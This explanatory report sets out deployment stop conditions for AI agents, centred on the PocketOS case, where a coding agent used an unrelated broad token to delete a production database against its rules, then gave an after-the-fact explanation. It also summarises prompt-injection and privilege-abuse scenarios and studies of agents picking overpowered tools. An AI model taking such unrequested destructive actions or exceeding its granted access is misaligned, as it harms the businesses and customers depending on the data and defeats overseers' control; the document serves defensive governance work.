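# Stop conditions for deploying AI systems: excessive privileges, missing audit logs, live write access and no way to roll back

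## What a stop condition is, and the case of a deleted database

A stop condition is a stated fact about a system that bars its deployment, or any expansion of its use, for as long as the fact holds, even if the system's other results are good. One example is that the system's actions are not recorded. A deployment review board applies these conditions. The term here covers whoever has authority to approve, limit or refuse the use of a system, which in a small company may be one person.

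The rules matter most for AI systems that take actions. An AI-assisted system is any software in which an AI model informs, proposes or carries out part of the work, and many such systems only produce text for a person to read. An agent is an AI system that chooses actions and takes them through other programs, with little or no human input between steps. Live Science's *'I violated every principle I was given'* lists the usual examples, which are searching files, writing code, using login keys and contacting outside services. Each request that an agent sends to another program, such as a database query or a payment, is a tool call. Most tool calls that matter need a credential, which is a password, key or token that proves identity and carries privileges (permissions to read, change, delete or run something). The receiving program checks the credential but usually doesn't check whether the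 action is a good idea.

Software companies also tend to keep two copies of their systems. Production is the live system that users depend on, and staging is the copy for testing, where a mistake is supposed to do no harm.

Four stop conditions come up again and again once an agent can reach anything valuable:

- The system holds privileges that its task does not need.
- No audit log exists, meaning no protected record of who or what did which action, when, on whose authority and with what result.
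- The system has live write access, so it can change production data, settings or equipment directly.
- Nobody can roll back a bad change, that is, return the system to a known earlier state.

Excessive privileges, missing logs and missing rollback are defects, but live write access is a capability and often the whole reason for having an agent. An agent that issues refunds or repairs servers has to write to a live system. A board may be able to accept this access if the agent has narrow privileges, a reliable log and a working rollback. If any of these is missing, live write access becomes a reason to stop.

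A risk score, unlike a stop condition, lets high marks offset a serious defect. Suppose a board marks a system out of ten on accuracy, speed, cost, user satisfaction and the ability to undo its changes, and passes anything that averages seven. Four nines and a zero average 7.2, so a system whose changes nobody can undo passes. The board could give that item more weight, but a zero guarantees failure only if its item carries more than 30% of the total. Weighting all three defects this heavily would leave less than 10% for how well the system does its job.

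The argument for not letting a system's strengths offset such a weakness is that they concern different things. Accuracy makes bad actions rarer, but it doesn't reduce the damage when one happens or help anyone find out about it. Stop conditions are blunt, so they will sometimes hold back a system that would have done more good than harm.

### The PocketOS deletion

PocketOS is a small company that provides software to car rental businesses for reservations, payments, customer records and vehicle tracking. On Friday 24 April 2026, an AI coding agent deleted the company's production database.

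The two main accounts of the deletion come from parties with something to defend. They agree on nearly every step of what happened but differ on who was to blame. Crane, the founder, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* about 30 hours after the deletion, when he still believed that months of data were gone. Railway, which hosted the database, responded with *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, by Abdelwahab, one of its engineers.

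The agent was part of Cursor, an AI code editor, and ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. During a routine task in staging, the test copy of the system, it hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume (Railway's term for a block of persistent storage). Nobody had asked it to delete anything. A reviewer who looked only at the assigned task would have found no live write access, because the task was in staging.

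To carry out the deletion, the agent searched for a credential and found an API token in a file unrelated to its task. An API is the interface through which one program sends requests to another, and this token gave access to Railway's. Crane had created it to add and remove web domains, but it carried authority over everything in the account, including the ability to delete production volumes and destroy the company's data. This met the first stop condition, excessive privileges, because the token gave far more access than its purpose required.

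Whose fault was that? Crane writes that nobody could limit Railway's tokens at all and that every one was "effectively root", engineers' shorthand for unlimited. Abdelwahab lists narrower kinds, restricted to one workspace, one project or one environment within a project, and concedes that the creation screens did not make the right choice obvious. He is probably right that narrower tokens existed. But as he describes them, they limit where a token works, and what Crane needed was a limit on what it could do. A token confined to the production project, where the company's domains presumably lived, might well have deleted the same volume. (Railway did offer a route with finer permissions, but it had designed that one for third-party apps.)

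The token gave a staging agent live write access to production that no one had knowingly granted. The agent sent a single tool call, volumeDelete, with the identifier of a production volume. Railway's API ran the deletion at once, without asking for confirmation. Crane puts the time at nine seconds. According to Abdelwahab, the request was authenticated, and the API handled it exactly as it would have handled one from a deployment script. The identity check worked, but the token allowed too much. A legal commentary on Mondaq wrongly calls the request "unauthenticated", which misidentifies the fault.

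The deletion also destroyed the backups, because Railway kept a volume's backups on the volume itself. By February 2026, Railway's documentation listed this as a caveat: "Wiping a volume deletes all backups." The newest copy PocketOS could still use was three months old. The company could not roll back the deletion on its own and knew of no other way to reverse it.

If a person had deleted the same volume through Railway's dashboard, they would have had 48 hours to undo it. The API had no such delay. In *Postgress volume lost*, antjanlaban (2026), another customer, described deleting the wrong one of two volumes with the same API request on 13 April, eleven days earlier. A Railway employee replied that such deletions were immediate and permanent. The post doesn't mention an agent. People already faced this hazard, and an agent that searches for keys and acts in seconds made it easier to trigger.

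On the Saturday, rental businesses had customers at the counter but no record of who they were. Crane spent the day helping the businesses rebuild their bookings from Stripe payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

Crane insists that he was paying for the best model the industry sells, inside a leading coding tool, with explicit safety rules written into the project. All of this would improve a risk score, but none of it limited what the token could delete. ServiceNow's *Learnings from when an AI agent goes rogue*, based on a later interview with Crane, describes him scrolling through the rules file on camera, including its ban on destructive commands unless the user requests them. The agent had these rules available and sent the deletion request anyway. Crane concludes that such instructions are "advisory, not enforcing".

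A board might not have caught the problem with the token, though. Crane says he had no idea what it could do, so if a reviewer had asked, he would have honestly said that it managed domains. Finding the defect required someone to look up or test the token's actual permissions.

### The "confession" and the log

Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the database. The agent listed the project's safety rules, said it had guessed that deleting a staging volume would affect only staging, and wrote, "I violated every principle I was given". Crane presents this reply as the agent "on the record, in writing", and the confession made headlines around the world.

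The agent generated this explanation afterwards, in answer to a question from an angry user. That makes it different from an audit log, which records each action as it happens and is protected from later changes. The passage Crane quotes also gives no time and identifies neither the token nor the volume. Language models produce text that fits the conversation so far, so a differently worded question might have produced a different explanation. Live Science reports that earlier studies have found agents telling users what will appease them.

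The rules that the agent recites in its reply are in the file that Crane showed on camera. But the claim that would matter most to an investigator, that the agent took the volume to be a staging one, is supported only by what the agent wrote afterwards. ServiceNow warns that a fluent explanation after the fact may have no causal connection to what happened. The company sells software for governing agents, so it has an interest in finding fault with ungoverned ones, but its warning is right. Its interviewer asked Crane whether the reply came from the session that did the deleting or from a new one that he had asked to interpret events.

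Darren Guccione, co-founder of the security company Keeper Security, was less cautious. In ITPro's *Nine seconds was all it took*, he finds the agent's explanation "revealing" and diagnoses a failure of access control. His diagnosis seems correct, but it follows from the token alone, without the agent's explanation.

PocketOS is not a clear example of missing audit logs, because ServiceNow describes both a Cursor session log with the chain of steps and a deletion event in Crane's Railway dashboard. The records are weakest on the part of the definition about who or what acted. Railway's documentation in June 2026 listed a user, Railway's staff and Railway's own automation as the types of actor in its audit logs, but not a customer's agent. A deletion sent with Crane's token would presumably be recorded as the act of a user, and establishing that software had sent it would require matching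 Railway's entry against Cursor's log. It is arguable whether that counts as a reliable record, and a strict board would say it does not.

### How much data came back

Press accounts conflict on whether PocketOS recovered all its data. Techzine reported that the company could not fully recover its data from recent months. Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026) reports that the data was restored "apparently in full".

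Railway and Crane, the two parties in a position to know, both say the data was recovered. Abdelwahab writes that the customer is running again "with all their data". Crane announced the recovery on X on the Sunday or Monday after the deletion (press accounts differ), and *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database* (Leib, 2026) quotes him as saying that Railway's chief executive "got our data restored within 30 minutes". Only Railway says that all the data was recovered, but Crane has not disputed this in any of these accounts. Techzine's version matches Crane's first post, which he wrote before the recovery, and this is the most likely reason for the disagreement.

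Both men count the 30 minutes from when Crane and the chief executive, Jake Cooper, made direct contact. Crane says he had tagged Cooper publicly within ten minutes of the deletion. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that PocketOS waited two days for the data and ran on the three-month-old copy in the meantime. The best reading is therefore a full recovery after about two days of disruption.

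A review board could not have relied on that recovery as a rollback. Railway keeps offsite "disaster backups" in case of hardware failure or the loss of a data centre, and Abdelwahab says that the customer's own backups only appeared unavailable in the dashboard; he does not say which copies the restoration used. Crane could not start the process himself, and more than 30 hours after the deletion he still could not find out whether recovery was possible. On 13 April, a customer in a similar position had asked about infrastructure-level copies and was told only that the deletion was permanent.

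Railway then changed the API so that volumes deleted through it stay recoverable for 48 hours, as they already did when deleted through the dashboard. It announced the change on 1 May in a changelog entry, *Undoable volume deletes, standard SSH, auto-deploy toggle* (2026). Abdelwahab adds that the company also delayed the deletion of the backups. In August, an automated support reply in *Detached volume cannot be deleted* (2026) told a customer that the window "cannot be shortened", even by staff. This is useful because an agent with a powerful token might otherwise shorten it.

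The repair is limited. In August 2026 Railway was still warning customers that wiping a volume, rather than deleting it, removes all of its backups, and that these backups do not protect against deletion of the volume itself. A reply to muckenhammer-create (2026), in *Production Data Loss*, makes the same distinction and suggests that the 48 hours apply to deleted volumes but not to wiped ones. Abdelwahab promised only to take another look at how customers choose tokens. The 48-hour window therefore makes one operation reversible but does not reduce the excess privilege. An agent that found an account-wide token in a stray file could still delete the volume, and the owner would have two days to notice.

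## How review boards write a rule that can stop a deployment

In a small company, the person who can refuse a deployment may also be the one who wants it. Larger organisations tend to give that power to a named official or a committee.

In US federal agencies, one senior official decides whether a computer system may operate. Under Special Publication 800-37, a risk management framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), this "authorizing official" reads the system's security evidence and either accepts the risk in writing or denies authorisation. A denied system doesn't go into operation, and if it is already running, the agency halts it.

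*A framework for the oversight and local deployment of safe and high-quality prediction models* (Bedoya et al., 2022) describes how a committee at Duke Health, a hospital group in North Carolina, takes algorithms that inform clinical decisions through a series of checkpoints. One stage is a silent evaluation, in which the model runs on current patient data but clinicians don't see its output. This resembles withholding live write access until reviewers have the other evidence, because the model can read the live system but can't affect a patient's care.

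OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board to review OpenAI's models before release. In late 2022, Microsoft ran a small test in India of a version of its Bing search engine using an early form of GPT-4. Microsoft confirmed to the New York Times in 2024 that the board had not reviewed the test beforehand. A board can only stop a deployment that is submitted to it for review, so its rules have to state whether a test counts as a deployment.

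### What the rule has to specify

A usable trigger for stopping a deployment is a fact that someone can check, for example that the agent can delete production data and its task doesn't include deleting any. Two reviewers could disagree about whether the same agent passes a rule like "The agent must not have excessive privileges." Missing logs and missing rollback can also be written as checkable facts. The trigger for live write access needs two conditions: the system can change production, and the board lacks proof of narrow privileges, a reliable log or a working rollback.

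The rule also has to state what evidence the board wants and what counts as a pass. Amazon Web Services' *AGENTOPS06-BP03 Establish SME-driven validation and business approval workflows* lists checkpoints without pass criteria as a common mistake, because approvers then reach inconsistent decisions. For privileges, the rule can require that the system have no delete permissions it doesn't need. For rollback, the rule needs numerical limits, such as a full restore within four hours that loses no more than fifteen minutes of data. The evidence must also describe the system that will run in deployment. The World Economic Forum's *AI Agents in Action* (2026), a playbook written with the consultancy Capgemini, requires teams to tie test results to a specific configuration. Otherwise a team could test a safer configuration of its agent and deploy a riskier one.

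Deciding which uses the rule covers can be difficult, as the main US federal policy on government use of AI shows. The White House budget office (OMB) published the policy in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (Vought, 2025) sets minimum practices for "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. The memorandum presumes that AI used this way in pre-employment screening is high-impact. In August 2026, however, the government's personnel agency (OPM) told agencies that AI which supports the evaluation of applicants probably isn't high-impact, according to *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (Alder, 2026).

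MeriTalk's *OPM Tells Agencies to Expand AI Across Federal Hiring* explains that OPM does not consider AI output a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the applicant's record before deciding. If the official simply ratifies the output, the use is high-impact. This reading of the memorandum is defensible, but it would make a poor trigger for a stop rule. Unlike a credential's permissions, which are the same whoever is on duty, the test depends on how carefully a busy recruiter reads. The same software with the same settings could therefore fall inside or outside the rule, and nobody can verify which before deployment.

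Pilots are another gap, because M-25-21 exempts them from the minimum practices if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's Chief AI Officer certifies them. Agencies must still apply the practices where practicable. The exemption makes sense for a tool that drafts letters, but much less for an agent with write access. The PocketOS deletion took one tool call and nine seconds, so it could have happened just as easily in a short trial on one project.

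M-25-21 requires large agencies to convene an AI governance board, with a chair at deputy-secretary level and members from cybersecurity, legal, privacy and other offices. The board coordinates policy, but under the memorandum, trained officials at "the lowest appropriate level" decide whether to accept risk, preferably people who answer for the project's results. These people know the system well and have the most to gain from approving it. An independent reviewer from elsewhere in the agency must comment on the impact assessment, but the memorandum doesn't give that reviewer a veto. The World Economic Forum asks for approval from both the owner of the deployment and an accountable risk owner, which suits a stop condition better because either can refuse.

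A rule must also cover what happens when the approver doesn't answer. AWS suggests automatic approval for low-risk changes and a backup approver for the rest. A change to a prompt's wording can safely be approved without an answer, but not a new credential. AWS puts new tool integrations in its middle tier and new categories of tool in the top one, so a team in a hurry could describe database access as either.

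An approval needs an end date and a list of changes that end it early. The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence* tells departments to reassess an agent if its tools, data sources, permissions or scope change. With only an end date, an agent approved to read a database in January could be writing to it by March without a new review.

### A rule for a coding agent

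Here is one complete rule for an agent like the one at PocketOS. The time limits are illustrative.

1. This rule covers every AI coding agent whose assigned work is in staging, including trials and pilots.
2. The agent must not run if it can reach any credential that can change or delete production data, the storage that holds the data, or the backups. It can reach a credential if the account it runs under can read the file or setting that contains it.
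3. The team supplies a scan for credentials across everything that account can read, and a list of each credential's permissions, taken from the service that issued it. An engineer also uses each credential to try to change and delete a disposable database, its storage and its backup, which the team has set up in production for this purpose. The team supplies the results.
4. The agent passes if the services refuse every attempt and its own database credential works only in staging and expires when the job ends. A single successful attempt is a fail, whatever the credential was meant for.
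5. A missing item counts as a fail, as does one that is more than 30 days old or describes a different configuration.
6. The head of infrastructure decides, or a named deputy. The project's leader cannot. No reply means no.
7. Approval lasts 90 days. It ends at once if anyone changes the agent's model, tools or permissions, or the account it runs under.

*Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its counterparts in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, recommends replacing long-lived keys with credentials that expire when the job is complete. It also recommends limiting access to the exact resources, operations and times that the task needs.

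The rule covers any credential that can delete the data, because the PocketOS token belonged to the hosting account. A reviewer who checked only the database passwords could have approved the agent. A scan would probably have found the token, as the agent did, though scanners do miss keys in unfamiliar formats. The trial deletion would then have shown what the token allowed, so nobody would have had to predict that the agent would search for keys.

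This rule can still miss credentials added after approval. A developer could save a new production token in a readable folder the next day, and the agent could find it long before the 90 days were up. Daily scans would shorten the time a new token goes unnoticed. An agent whose job is to change production would fail this rule by design, so the rule would need a different trigger for it. The board would have to ask whether the credential permits anything beyond the assigned changes, and then look at the log and the rollback.

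### When the evidence is missing

Teams will object most to the fifth clause because it treats an agent they have not yet tested as if it had failed the test, even though the agent may be sound.

A blank answer should count as a failure because the team can find out what its credentials do far more easily than the board can. If blanks pass, the easiest way through the review is not to check, and a team that suspects a bad answer has the most reason to leave the question blank. The case is even stronger for audit logs, because a team that can't produce a record of what its agent did last week has more or less shown that it has no reliable log.

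US agencies had until 3 April 2026 to meet the minimum practices in M-25-21 or stop using the AI concerned, and some agencies' records were still incomplete after the deadline. NASA told a reporter that its one high-impact use had the proper guardrails, according to FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*. But NASA's own inventory listed the monitoring protocols as still in progress and the independent review as incomplete. The Environmental Protection Agency's one deployed high-impact use also hadn't met all the requirements, and the agency described its checks as under way. Neither system would pass under a rule that counted missing evidence as a failure.

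This strictness costs money. Suppose an agent would save a company $1,000 per working day, and collecting the evidence delays it by two days and takes $3,000 of engineers' time, for a total cost of $5,000. If a deletion would cost the company $200,000, collecting the evidence pays for itself when it lowers the chance of a deletion during the approval period by more than 2.5 percentage points. For an agent that could at worst ruin a $2,000 test environment, the evidence would always cost more than it could save. Boards can only guess the chance of a deletion, but they can judge the size of the possible loss more easily, so it's a sensible basis for deciding which systems the rule should cover.

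Too many checks can also lead staff to bypass the process, which AWS warns happens in emergencies. It recommends automated validation alone for minor changes, so that people can spend their time reviewing changes such as an increase in autonomy. The warning is plausible, although AWS sells the tools for this automation.

A vendor may refuse to share some of the evidence the team needs. M-25-21 still requires an agency without access to the code, model or data to test the system another way, for example by sending it queries and observing the outputs. A credential is easier to test, because the customer can try it out whatever the vendor discloses.

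The default is also harder to apply to a system that people already depend on, because switching it off can itself cause harm. The memorandum tells agencies to discontinue non-compliant AI "safely", which allows an orderly return to the old process. A board has much less to weigh before launch, when a refusal simply keeps the existing process in place.

### How binding the published rules are

The five-country guidance from May 2026 is advisory, and recommends that organisations use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks and never give them broad or unrestricted access. An appendix of prerequisites includes least privilege (only the permissions the task needs, for only as long as it needs them) and expiring credentials, but logs and rollback appear only among the best practices in the main text. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners call monitoring and human oversight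 "essential prerequisites", but the document gives nobody the power to enforce them. Limiting agents to low-risk tasks might not have protected PocketOS, since the agent's staging task looked low-risk.

Canada's guide is also mostly a list of things departments "should" do. It covers all four subjects but qualifies its advice on several of them. Agents should be read-only by default "where possible" and their actions reversible "where feasible". The guide comes closest to a stop condition on rollback, where it says legal reviews should identify uses for which an agent would be inappropriate if its actions couldn't be fully undone. It also refers departments to a separate Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which may impose other duties.

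The Australian Government's agentic AI standard has 25 numbered criteria under eight statements, plus a statement on decommissioning carried over from the government's general AI standard. A board can use the numbers to record exactly which criterion a system failed. However, the standard describes its contents as best-practice guidance, and its introduction places rollback and kill switches (controls that halt an agent at once) under decommissioning. A board that wanted proof of rollback before launch would have to apply that requirement earlier than the standard does.

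| Source | Privileges | Audit log | Live write access | Rollback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Minimum access, expiring credentials | Comprehensive logs that agents cannot write to | Human approval for high-impact actions | Versioning and rollback mechanisms |
| Government of Canada | Limited and documented permissions | Full log that the agent cannot change | Read-only by default where possible | Reversible where feasible |
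| Australian Government | Access controls on tools | Auditable reasoning logs | Defined decision points and approvals | Restoration of the last safe state |
| World Economic Forum | Permissions enforced by technical controls | Traceable record of consequential events | Actions sorted into permitted, conditional and prohibited | Ability to revert workflows without delay |
| Vought (M-25-21) | Not named | Not named; traceability of monitoring where possible | Not named; human oversight required | Not named; fail-safe when practicable |

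No published board charter appears to list these four conditions together as grounds for refusal. This report draws them from guidance such as the World Economic Forum's playbook. The playbook comes closest in form to a stop rule because it sends a deployment that misses its criteria back to the previous steps, but it applies only to organisations that adopt it.

M-25-21 imposes the strongest consequence but covers the four conditions least. If a high-impact use doesn't comply with the minimum practices, the agency "must safely discontinue" it. Those practices are testing, an impact assessment, monitoring, training, human oversight, appeals and feedback from users. One likely reason for the gap is that access controls and logging normally belong to the NIST-style security authorisation, which the AI review doesn't replace, as Vought notes twice. A federal agent may therefore have to pass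 two separate reviews. An agency could also conclude that a coding agent isn't high-impact, even if it has a key that can delete a database, because the definition depends on what the AI's output decides and whom it affects. The memorandum doesn't cover national security systems, and its minimum practices don't bind the intelligence agencies.

The requirement to discontinue had some effect. The Department of Labor told FedScoop, which had contacted 28 agencies, that it had paused or discontinued every use that didn't meet the requirements. The Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance fields for 90 deployed high-impact uses and moved four others back to pre-deployment or retired them, though FedScoop doesn't report whether those four had failed a requirement. The Department of Energy reclassified two deployed uses of Microsoft's Copilot assistants as not high-impact, and the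 Environmental Protection Agency did the same with a records management system. Reclassification removed the requirements without adding any safeguards, though it may well have been correct, since an office assistant is seldom the principal basis for a decision about anyone's rights.

An agency's Chief AI Officer may waive a requirement for a specific system on either of two grounds, after a written risk assessment. One is that compliance would leave people's safety or rights at greater risk overall, and the other is that it would be "an unacceptable impediment" to work the agency considers critical. The first ground is easy to defend, but the second can be interpreted broadly because almost any project team can describe its work as critical.

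The waiver procedure is stricter. The Chief AI Officer can't delegate the decision, must confirm each waiver every year, and must report it to OMB within 30 days. The agency must also publish a summary of each waiver and its justification, as far as law and policy allow. Agencies had barely used the clause by April 2026. FedScoop found one waiver at the Department of Energy, which had waived the independent review of a document search tool at Los Alamos. The department had classified the tool as not high-impact, so it apparently didn't need the waiver.

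The memorandum still appears to be in force in October 2026. OPM applied it to hiring in August. An executive order of 29 September directs agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but it doesn't require them to reissue older documents, according to National Law Review's *The White House Adopts "Super Intelligence" Terminology and Launches SI-Powered America.gov*.

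The Department of Homeland Security's revised AI directive contains a much wider waiver. It lets the Chief AI Officer waive any of the directive's requirements, including its prohibitions, and experts have objected, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. MeriTalk's *Policy Change Lets DHS CAIO Waive AI Limits* notes that the clause doesn't authorise exceptions to law, regulation or governmentwide policy. M-25-21 is governmentwide policy, so the department should still need the memorandum's narrower waiver to keep a non-compliant high-impact system running. But the officer can waive the department's own prohibitions, such as the one against officials making arrests solely on the basis of AI output, unless a law or another policy also requires them.

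## Excessive privileges

An AI system's excess privileges are the permissions it can use but doesn't need for its approved task. For example, an agent whose task is to read orders has excess privileges if it can also change and delete them.

The computer scientists Saltzer and Schroeder set out the principle of least privilege in 1975, together with the rule that the default should be no access. *From Attack Surface to Defense Architecture* (2026) quotes them and argues that coding agents routinely reverse this default, because once installed they inherit the files, credentials and network access of the person running them.

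Whether a privilege is excessive depends on the task as well as the system. *SkillScope* (2026) gives the example of an add-on that collects information about the computer it runs on and sends off a report. This is legitimate if the user asked for such a report but excessive otherwise.

### Why the list of roles understates the excess

The list of roles that an administrator has given an agent may not show all of the agent's permissions. A role can inherit the permissions of a wider role, which the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners name as one cause of agents having more access than they need. An agent that signs in through a shared account can do whatever the account's other users can do. Any key in a file that the agent can read also adds to its permissions, as the stray token did at PocketOS.

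Suppose a company wants an agent to tell customers where their orders are. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) scores permissions from 1 for the least risky to 3 for the riskiest, and this example weights them the same way.

| Permission | How the agent gets it | Needed? | Weight if excess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read orders | Its own role | Yes | – |
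| Read delivery status | Its own role | Yes | – |
| Reply to support tickets | Its own role | Yes | – |
| Issue refunds | Its own role | No | 3 |
| Read the staff wiki | Inherited from the "all staff" role | No | 1 |
| Export customer contact details | Inherited from the "all staff" role | No | 2 |
| Change orders | Database login shared with the billing program | No | 3 |
| Delete orders | Database login shared with the billing program | No | 3 |
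| Delete the production database | Key in a settings file the agent can read | No | 3 |

The agent can use nine permissions, and the six it doesn't need have a total weight of 15. A reviewer who reads only the agent's own role sees four permissions, including one the agent doesn't need, which has a weight of 3.

The weights help a team decide which privileges to remove first. But a board that passed any agent scoring under ten would again be letting good marks offset a serious defect. It would do better to tolerate the wiki access and refuse any excess privilege with a weight of 3.

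Even a permission that the task needs can be too broad. An agent answering a customer has to read that customer's order, but a "read orders" permission covers every customer's orders. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) defines least privilege at several levels, including the tools an agent can see, the record, recipient or amount named in each request, the data returned, and the authority the agent passes to a helper agent. A role list usually describes only the coarsest of these levels.

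Finding out which permissions a task needs takes some experimentation. *Aletheia* (2026) describes a method for coding agents in which the agent does a task with every permission it has requested, then starts again from the original project with one permission removed. If the second result still passes the functional tests, the task didn't need that permission. The agent may find another way to do the task without the permission, which shows that the permission was only a convenience.

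This method can mislead in two ways. A permission that is needed once a year will look unnecessary in an ordinary run. And if the agent can get the delivery status from either the company's database or the courier's website, the task will still work without either one, but not without both. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) covers cases like this, where a task has more than one minimal set of permissions, and recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the access. The choice affects security because access to the courier's site exposes far less than access to the database.

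Records of past use are an easier way to judge which permissions are needed. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites one vendor's analysis of cloud accounts, which found that they used only 1% of their permissions. This is vendor data about accounts in general, and a permission nobody has used yet may still be needed in an emergency. But it suggests that a team copying an existing account for its agent will give the agent many permissions it doesn't need.

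### How the excess causes harm

The simplest harm from excessive privileges is that an agent's mistakes can do more damage. *Overeager Coding Agents* (2026) describes a test in which a user casually asks an agent to clean up a folder containing two project files, two junk files and an old backup of credentials. The request covers only the junk files, and no attacker is involved. If the agent also deletes the credentials, it has misjudged an ordinary request, and the mistake does damage only because the agent had permission to delete that file.

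Excessive privileges are more dangerous when an attacker is involved. A "confused deputy" is a program that uses its own authority on behalf of someone who lacks it. Agents are prone to this because a language model receives both its instructions and the material it is working on as text. In an attack called prompt injection, someone plants a command in an email, a web page or a source file, and the model may follow it. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) cites a study in which such attacks succeeded up to 84% of the time against commercial coding editors.

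The five-country guidance from the Australian Signals Directorate and its partners gives a hypothetical example of a procurement agent with excessive privileges. To avoid friction, an organisation gives the agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews the permissions only at launch. Other agents come to trust its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the agent's workflow and gains the agent's privileges through it. The attacker can now use carefully worded requests to change contracts and approve payments, which no ordinary user could do. These actions trigger no alerts because the agent is authorised to take them.

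The attacker in this scenario never breaks into the payment system, so hardening that system would not have helped much. An agent that could draft a payment but not approve one would have been far less useful to the attacker. In another of the guidance's scenarios, an insider asks an update agent to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes the logs because it can write anywhere on the disk, even though the insider is outside the privileged IT group. Both agents would pass an identity check, but nothing checks whether the person behind the request has the authority to make it.

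Permissions can also outlast the reason for them. The guidance describes a support agent that receives broad access at start-up and then relies on stored authorisation decisions. When an attacker compromises a scheduling component, the agent can still call sensitive account functions that should have required a new check each time. From there the attacker reaches the agents that handle billing and refunds. *Lingering Authority* (2026) uses its title as the term for a smaller version of the same fault, in which access justified by one step of a task stays open after that step ends. A board can easily miss this kind of excess because it may arise only after the review.

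### OWASP's three causes

The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit, publishes a list of the main security risks in applications built on language models. OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* lists three causes of excessive agency: excessive functionality, excessive permissions and excessive autonomy.

Its example is an assistant that summarises incoming email using a mail tool that can also send messages. An attacker emails the user hidden instructions to search the inbox for sensitive information and forward it, and the assistant complies. Each cause has its own fix. The developer could use a tool that only reads mail (functionality), sign in to the mail service with read-only access (permissions), or require the user to press "send" on every message (autonomy).

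The subtraction at the start of this section should cover both functionality and permissions. Reducing either would stop this attack, as long as the mail tool is the agent's only way into the mailbox. If the agent can also run shell commands (arbitrary instructions to the operating system), it may be able to write its own program for sending mail, and then only the limit on the mail account would still stop the attack. Boards should therefore give more credit when the receiving service refuses a permission than when a tool lacks a function. Autonomy is a separate matter, because an agent with exactly the right permissions may still need a person to approve its actions.

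Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* (2026) reports that OWASP moved excessive agency from sixth place to third in August 2026. The ranking partly reflects what practitioners worry about. Prompt injection is first, though it wouldn't make the top ten on recorded incidents alone. OWASP attributes the low number of incidents to teams working hard to prevent them.

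### Whether agents leave excess privileges unused

Excessive privileges would matter less if agents reliably chose the least powerful tool that could do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (2026), using eleven models and 544 simulated scenarios. Each scenario offered three ordinary tools and three more powerful ones, and any of the six could complete the task. In one scenario, the agent has to change an employee's manager. It can file the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database and skip the checks. The ordinary tools at first returned temporary errors, such as a failed connection.

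Six of the models each used a powerful tool in more than 30% of scenarios before trying all the ordinary ones. Three stayed below 10%, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Errors made this more common. GPT-5.2 started with a powerful tool in only 5 scenarios, but switched to one in 13 scenarios after trying a single ordinary tool and in 35 after trying two. The PocketOS agent also began searching for a key after an error.

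One possible reason is that the models couldn't tell which tools were powerful. In *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026) reran the 544 scenarios on eight models with a label added to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10". These labels reduced premature use of powerful tools by up to 19.3 percentage points, while labels in the same format about response times had no such effect. On most models, though, the privilege labels mainly delayed the move to a powerful tool until the ordinary ones had each failed once.

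Labels worked better with an instruction to prefer the least privilege. The share of scenarios that the agent completed without any powerful tool rose on seven of the eight models, with the largest rise from 18.8% to 51.1%. Even then, that model either didn't finish or used a tool it didn't need in almost half the scenarios. All eight models are older than Claude Sonnet 5.5, which the researchers used to draft the labels, so current models may do better.

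Training can further reduce agents' use of excess authority. Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, trained a small model on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. It completed 98.48% of test runs safely, up from 64.36%, and the rate of excess-authority errors fell from 4.56% to 0.79%. These figures come from one selected training run, so they may overstate the method's benefits. Task success and security improved together, which is encouraging because restrictions imposed from outside tend to reduce task success somewhat.

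All of these results are rates, which is a problem for a board because even a low rate can allow a serious error. At 0.79%, an agent that runs a thousand tasks a week would still make about eight such errors a week. If one of them can delete the production database, the rate is too high. Parkinson and colleagues describe visible privileges as a complement to enforcement, not a substitute for it.

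### Removing the excess

The first remedy is to give each agent its own identity, because the other remedies depend on it. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners want every agent to have its own cryptographic keys and an entry in a trusted registry, with access denied to any agent or key that isn't in the registry. In the order-status example, giving the agent its own database login would take away its ability to change and delete orders and leave the billing program unaffected. Helper agents need their own identities too. *Authority Is Not a String* notes that a single policy for a whole task can't give two agents different authority, so a helper that only reads test results would get all the authority the main agent has.

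Short-lived credentials keep permissions from lasting long after they are needed, and they make a stolen key less useful. They don't limit what an agent can do while they are valid. A ten-minute token with the same permissions would have left more than enough time for the PocketOS deletion.

Limiting permissions to the task is more powerful but more likely to break things. Noyan, an independent researcher, measured both effects using 600 written tasks for an invented company with six departments. Each task listed the permissions it needed, out of a possible 15. Noyan trained a classifier, a small language model, on 500 of the tasks to read a task's description and predict the permissions required, then tested it on the other 100.

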